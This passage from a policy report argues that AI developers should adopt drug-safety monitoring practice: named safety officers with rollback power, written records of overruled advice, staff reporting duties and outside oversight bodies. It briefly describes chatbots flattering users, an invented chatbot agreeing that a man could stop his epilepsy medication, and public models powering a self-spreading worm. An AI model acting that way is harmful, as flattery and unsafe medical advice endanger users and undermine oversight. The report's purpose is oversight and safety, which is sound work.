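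The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent to every chatbot in both years, so the tripling of conversations reflects only the growth in users. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI says error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The fall in the share of bad responses is more believable, if the improvement in the tests carried over to real conversations.

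A simple count of incidents would have been worse. In one public database, the researchers' software found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025, it found 12 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries that described whole platforms. Deliberate harm was even harder to assess. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose how often they try and few people report failed attempts.

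### Why self-driving cars are easier

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods for tracking epidemics. It corrects incident counts for late reports, the amount of use and media attention, then places each type of harm in one of six phases, which range from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. This paper and Mengesha and colleagues' come from the same research group, so they don't independently support the approach.

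California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with a public database built from news stories. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Months fell in the same phase in both sources 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The number of incidents in the news was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although that fall was not statistically significant.

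They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They illustrate this, more as a demonstration than a test, by reading the news reports themselves and identifying when companies entered or left the Californian market.

Cars suit this kind of monitoring because a collision is a distinct physical event, distance is a reasonable measure of exposure, and a regulator can order a company to take its fleet off the road. Chatbots have no obvious measure of exposure equivalent to distance, because a conversation can range from a single question about a recipe to a thousand messages about a conspiracy.

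Signal detection is even harder for software that people run themselves. Abraham and colleagues had no usage logs for deepfake tools, which produce fake images, video or audio of real people. They estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight such tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each bookmark every two years. Bookmarks show interest in a tool but not how many fakes people made with it. The estimated risk moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the data. They caution that this result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk. Even a reliable signal would have been hard to act on, because nobody can recall software that anonymous users have already copied.

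## Which features of drug safety should AI developers adopt?

AI developers should adopt most of the ways drug companies organise safety work, though many need changes. A developer may alter a model every few weeks and can usually restore an earlier version within a day or so. In most places, developers also do not need a licence to sell a model, so regulators cannot withdraw one.

| Feature | Verdict | Main change for AI |
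|---|---|---|
| A named officer known to the authorities | Adopt | Let the officer restore an earlier version for a few days |
| Independence from the commercial function | Adapt | Cover user growth and launch dates as well as sales |
| Separation from developers | Adapt | Separate the decision but share data and expertise |
| A written record of overruled safety advice | Adopt | Accept concerns that staff cannot yet explain |
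| A duty on all staff to forward reports | Adopt | Include near misses and incidents during testing |
| A documented monitoring system open to inspection | Adopt | List what nobody monitors, and keep sensitive details confidential |
| Periodic benefit-risk reviews | Adapt | Review each main use separately, and again after major changes |
| An outside body that can see the data and order action | Adapt | Order rollbacks, and check models before their weights become public |
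| Government approval of each product before sale | Leave | If anything, certify the developer instead |

### A named officer

A warning about an AI model may reach the chief executive, an on-call engineer or a support contractor, none of whom is responsible for investigating it. If the company names an officer for this job, staff know where to send the warning and the authorities know whom to question. Stein and Dunlop proposed that AI companies make a senior employee, with a support team, accountable for managing risks after release and sharing information about them.

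There is little proof that requiring drug companies to have a qualified person for drug safety prevents harm. EU law has required the post since the 1990s, so there are no similar companies without one for comparison, and Roche had a qualified person while 80,000 reports went unread. The post is still worth copying because it costs little and lets an inspector ask what the officer knew and when, which makes other rules easier to enforce. AI developers should also copy the German duty to tell the authorities when the officer changes.

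The AI officer should be able to withdraw a model version without anyone else's approval, a power that the EU's qualified person does not have over drugs. Letting one person halt sales of a drug is risky because patients may have no substitute, but users of an AI model can usually go back to last month's version. The officer could be allowed to restore the previous version for up to seven days, after which the chief executive or a board committee would have to decide.

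A rollback can also do harm, because the new version may have closed a security hole or become better at recognising suicidal users, and businesses may have built software around it. Before rolling back, the officer should compare the two versions on other known risks. Sometimes a narrower measure is better, such as changing the model's standing instructions or switching off one feature.

### Independence from the commercial function

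Copied word for word, the German rule would make an AI company's safety officer independent only of sales and distribution. It would probably not have affected the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released because test users seemed to like it. In AI companies, commercial pressure also comes from people responsible for user growth, launch dates and fundraising, so the rule should cover them too. Japan's clause is a better model because it covers any department likely to hinder safety work.

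This kind of independence will probably help only modestly. The documents on Vioxx, Baycol and Avandia contain no order from a sales manager to change a safety finding, and sales staff at Novartis in Japan failed to pass on reports of side effects despite an independence rule. But developers would lose little by adopting it, because commercial staff rarely have technical knowledge that the officer needs. They do have usage data, which they should have to supply so that safety staff can calculate rates.

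Pay affects a safety officer's independence as much as reporting lines do. An officer whose bonus depends on launches isn't independent, whoever they report to. Shares are a harder problem, because AI companies pay many employees partly in shares and might struggle to recruit safety researchers without them. A company could make safety staff wait several years before selling their shares, so that they have more to lose from a later scandal and less to gain from an early launch.

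### Separation from developers

People close to a product are often the first to see that something is wrong with it, as they were at Merck, Bayer and OpenAI. They have been less reliable at deciding what a finding meant for their product. Merck's research division and, at first, Anthropic settled on explanations that favoured their products, and even the FDA's approval office resisted some evidence against drugs it had approved.

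Another reason to involve AI developers is that they know how their models were trained. OpenAI knew it had added users' ratings to its model's training, so it could trace the flattery there. An outsider would have seen the flattery but not known whether a new instruction would fix it or only hide it.

An independent assessor can reach a judgement more easily in AI than in medicine, because they can replay conversations through two versions of a model instead of relying on the developers' interpretation. To do this, the assessor needs direct access to both versions and the logs, and enough computing power. If safety staff have to borrow computing time from the teams whose work they are checking, those teams can slow the check down.

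The company should therefore have developers diagnose a problem but let someone else decide how to respond. Developers would hand over their data, explain the likely cause by a fixed deadline and argue for the remedy they prefer. The decision would go to someone who neither trained the model nor approved its release. Safety staff should get involved before release, as the Institute of Medicine recommended for the FDA. Otherwise they would have to learn about each new version after millions of people had started using it. An assessor who follows one team through many versions may come to share its outlook, so the company may need to rotate assessors and accept some loss of expertise.

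There is no good comparison between having independent assessors judge models and having developers judge their own. A company could gather some evidence by recording both groups' judgements for a year and checking which ones later findings supported. If the assessors rarely disagreed with the developers, or were usually wrong when they did, there would be little reason to keep the two groups separate.

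### A written record of overruled advice

Written records let outsiders reconstruct a dispute later, as auditors did with the FDA's delay over Bextra. It is less clear that records improve decisions. An executive who has to sign a reason for rejecting advice may think harder about the advice, or may only get better at writing justifications.

AI developers need to let testers enter vague concerns in the record. OpenAI's testers had no failed safety test to report, but they could have written that the model's tone seemed wrong, that they could not yet say why, and that they wanted two more weeks. The person who approved the launch would then have had to answer them in a few lines and set a date for checking whether they were right. Half a page is enough, and developers who release models often would stop using a longer form.

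Lawsuits are the main obstacle to putting safety warnings in writing. AI companies know that such warnings may be used as evidence in court, so managers may encourage staff to raise doubts by phone. A company can limit this by requiring the safety officer to agree or object in writing before any launch. The record should also go to a board committee, so that an executive who overrules the advice does not hold the only copy.

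Staff who report risks may still need legal protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. A whistleblower law that covers only illegal acts would not protect an employee who reported such a breach. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047.

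### A duty on all staff to forward reports

AI companies need a rule like the one at Novartis in Japan, which told every employee to forward reports of side effects without judging them first. More reports reached the safety department afterward. Early warnings at OpenAI reached the chief executive and on-call engineers, among others, so the rule should cover everyone, including contractors who answer complaints.

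The number of reports should be manageable. If each of 5,000 employees forwarded one concern a month, the safety team would receive about 230 each working day. At ten minutes each, a first reading would take 38 hours, a day's work for about five people. Users would send far more complaints, so software would have to sort those first, and staff would need to check samples of what it rejected.

Proposals differ on how much of this should go to the government. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that mandatory reporting should begin with a narrow set of severe events, while users and others report lesser harms voluntarily. They say broad criteria would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and note that the FDA's Sentinel monitoring programme began narrowly and expanded later. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view. GovAI, a research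 organisation, wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

These proposals are easier to reconcile if the company collects all reports and the law requires it to pass on only some of them. The company would still decide which reports met the legal test, and it might decide in its own favor. It should therefore log the reports it did not send, with reasons, so that an inspector can check a sample.

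Aviation is a better model than medicine for reporting near misses, because medical reporting starts with a patient who has been harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and they get some protection from penalties in return. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Under such a system, OpenAI might have reported its models' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

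Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers could exempt a developer from some mandatory reporting if it tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. Experience with drugs does not support this exemption. Drug companies test far more systematically than most industries and still have to report, because some harms appear only when millions of people take a drug. A developer whose model tests well can reasonably expect fewer reports but should still collect them.

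### A documented monitoring system open to inspection

EU drug companies keep a master file that describes how they monitor their medicines. An AI developer's version would list every model and product, the software that monitors each one, the people who read the alerts, the contractors who handle complaints and how long the company keeps its logs. It should also list what nobody monitors. Such a list would have shown an inspector that OpenAI was not using its monitoring software on its hacking tests.

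According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, so outsiders may struggle to compare two companies' safety frameworks. A fixed list of contents, like the one for the master file, would solve this.

The file should also list which records the company preserves. Sidhu and colleagues would keep technical records, such as what an AI agent did and what permissions it had, as well as records of who approved a change and how staff raised concerns about it. Investigators need the technical records to reconstruct what the model did, and the other records to tell whether the company had been warned.

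Publishing a description of every filter would help people evade them, so the full file should go to inspectors and a summary to the public. Because the file would go out of date quickly, the company could generate the list of models and monitors automatically each night and keep the old copies, so that an inspector could see what was running on the day of an incident.

Internal auditors can check the system between inspections if, like those in EU drug companies, they do not audit their own work. An auditor could send invented complaints to the support staff and count how many reach the safety team within a day. If 20 out of 20 arrived, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. With 300 successes in a row, that upper limit would fall to about 1 per cent. The auditor should give the results to the board, because an executive responsible for the failures has a reason to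 dispute the results.

California's SB 813 also sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The profession is new, and lawmakers are still learning about its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One likely pitfall is that assessors, like outsourced drug safety officers, will be reluctant to annoy a paying client.

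### Periodic benefit-risk reviews

Regular reviews make a company look at slow or scattered harms that never trigger an alert. But they can become a formality, as the renewals of Mediator's approval in France did.

Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits and harms for its approved use, but a general chatbot has no approved use. It writes code, tutors children and talks to lonely people. The time it saves programmers doesn't help someone whose delusions it has encouraged. If developers judged the whole model at once, the benefits of its most popular uses could obscure the harms of its worst ones. They should review each main use separately and ask whether they could reduce the harm without losing much of the benefit.

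Yearly reviews are also too infrequent for products that change often. If a developer releases a new version every six weeks, a yearly review covers eight or nine versions, most of which are no longer in use. A quarterly review that follows the product across versions would work better, with an extra review after a major change, such as giving a chatbot memory of earlier chats.

Large developers must already send California risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But these summaries cover only catastrophic risks from internal use, not benefits or everyday harm to users.

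Reviewers should first check whether the company did what it promised in the last review. Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action. GovAI similarly wants developers to write plans for fixing failures and wants someone to follow up on them.

### An outside body that can order action

Even with officers and written records, a company is still judging its own product. An outside body can overrule the company, but it needs a range of powers. Until 2007 the FDA had few powers short of withdrawing a drug. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI by creating only a power to shut models down. An official might hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on, and the developer would know it. The body should also be able to order a rollback, a warning, a study or the removal of one feature.

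Recent American proposals concentrate on emergencies. The November 2026 recommendations from the Governor of California call for a state power to order shutdowns, verified shutdown plans from developers, and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act combines an emergency power with independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

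A regulator also needs staff who can understand the information it receives. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the federal cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory incident reports may cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi and others write that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

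Outside researchers can help find harms. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership that academics began in 1998 and that found some serious drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone. AI companies publish much less about suspected harms than the FDA does, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testing.

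Some proposals would also protect developers. Gailmard and colleagues suggest not punishing companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent, and GovAI wants to pilot such safe harbours. The FDA's system offers narrower protection, covering doctors and others who report voluntarily, while manufacturers have to report anyway. A pilot could reasonably protect a developer from extra penalties for what it reports early, as long as victims could still sue and the developer could still be punished for ignoring its own safety advice.

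A separate body could hold the power to investigate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Roche's dispute with its inspectors suggests that a company might speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish it.

### Models with public weights

No regulator can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Nobody could have fixed those models by updating a central server.

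Monitoring is weaker too, because the developer receives no logs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting download and query counts from the sites that host models. A host can also remove a dangerous model or attach a warning, but these measures would affect only new users, not copies already on private computers.

For the most capable models, the important safety decision comes before the weights are public. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, where it can see problems and reverse changes. The safety officer's objection should count for more before the weights are released than before an ordinary update, because nobody can undo the release. Waiting would delay the benefits of public weights for research, competition and privacy, and the months on the developer's servers would not reveal dangers that appear only when someone modifies the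 model.

### Approval before sale

The FDA's strongest power is that a company needs its permission to sell a drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider a similar system for frontier AI, though it recommends that they take several preparatory steps first. Carpenter, who also led the research on FDA review deadlines, and Ezell discuss the idea's plausibility and pitfalls in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

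Approval suits a product that stays the same. An AI model's behaviour depends on instructions, filters and tools that its developer can change, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new approval. If every change needed one, OpenAI would have had to get permission for the change it made on a Sunday night to reduce its model's flattery. If few did, a company could get one version approved and then sell something quite different. A developer may also replace its model several times in the ten months that the FDA allows for a standard drug review. An agency that approves models might defend its earlier decisions, as the FDA's approval office did.

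The case for approval is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, as when a model's weights are made public or a model could help someone cause mass casualties. For ordinary releases, a government could instead certify the developer. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative under which a commission would review companies' protection plans and issue annual certifications that it could later revoke. Japan similarly makes a drug company's licence depend on its safety arrangements. However, revoking a developer's certificate would affect all its models at once, so a regulator would rarely dare to do it and would still rely mostly on smaller orders.

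### An invented signal

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot. Two weeks later, a woman emails customer support to say that her brother asked the chatbot whether he still needed his epilepsy tablets. It agreed that he could stop, and he had a seizure and spent two nights in hospital. Under the arrangement proposed here, the case would go as follows.

| When | Who acts | What happens | What the company records |
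|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Support worker | Forwards the email the same day without judging the cause | The email and the time someone first read it |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | Safety assessor | Classes the case as serious and stops the deletion of relevant logs | The model version, instructions and filters in use |
| Tuesday | Safety assessor | Compares the new version with the old one | The counts and the checks on the classifier |
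| Wednesday, noon | Developers | Explain the likely cause and propose a remedy | Their explanation and the data behind it |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | Safety officer | Restores the old version for up to seven days | The decision and the alternatives considered |
| Following Tuesday | Chief executive | Decides which version to offer | The officer's advice and the reasons for following or rejecting it |
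| Within 15 days of the first Monday | Safety officer | Reports to the outside body | The report and any reply |

The assessor asks the brother for permission to read his chats and meanwhile checks for similar cases. A classifier searches 200,000 conversations about prescription medicines from each version. It finds 12 in which the old version agreed that someone could stop a medicine without seeing a doctor, and 54 in which the new version did. Two clinicians confirm all 66. The classifier catches 80 per cent of known examples from the old version and 78 per cent from the new, so better detection does not explain the increase.

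The developers offer another explanation. The new version came with a health feature that may have attracted sicker users, who ask riskier questions. To test this, the assessor takes 2,000 stored conversations in which people asked about stopping a medicine and runs them through both versions. The old version gives the dangerous answer 5 times and the new one 23 times. Because both versions received the same questions, a change in users cannot explain the difference. The assessor's test shows that the new version is worse, but it takes the developers to find the likely cause, a round of training that rewarded the model for respecting users' choices.

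The safety officer checks that the old version is no worse on other serious risks, then restores it. If the company had published the weights, it could only have offered a corrected version and asked hosting sites to remove the faulty one.

By the following Tuesday, the developers have written new instructions for the model. The new version now gives the dangerous answer 9 times in the 2,000 conversations, compared with 5 for the old one. This gap could easily be chance, but the new version could also be giving the dangerous answer nearly twice as often. The officer wants to wait for a larger test. The chief executive points out that the evidence no longer shows a difference, and wants to bring the new version back because customers are asking for its better coding.

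The chief executive may overrule the officer, but has to write down the reason and send both opinions to the board's safety committee. Both opinions also go into the report to the outside body, which can ask for the data and order the company to keep the old version until the larger test is finished. If the seizure counts as serious harm to health, the EU's voluntary code would also give the company 15 days to report it. California's current law would probably not require a report.

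The record also sets a date two weeks later for running 10,000 conversations through both versions. If the new version gives the dangerous answer 45 times and the old one 25 times, the officer can restore the old version again, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100.
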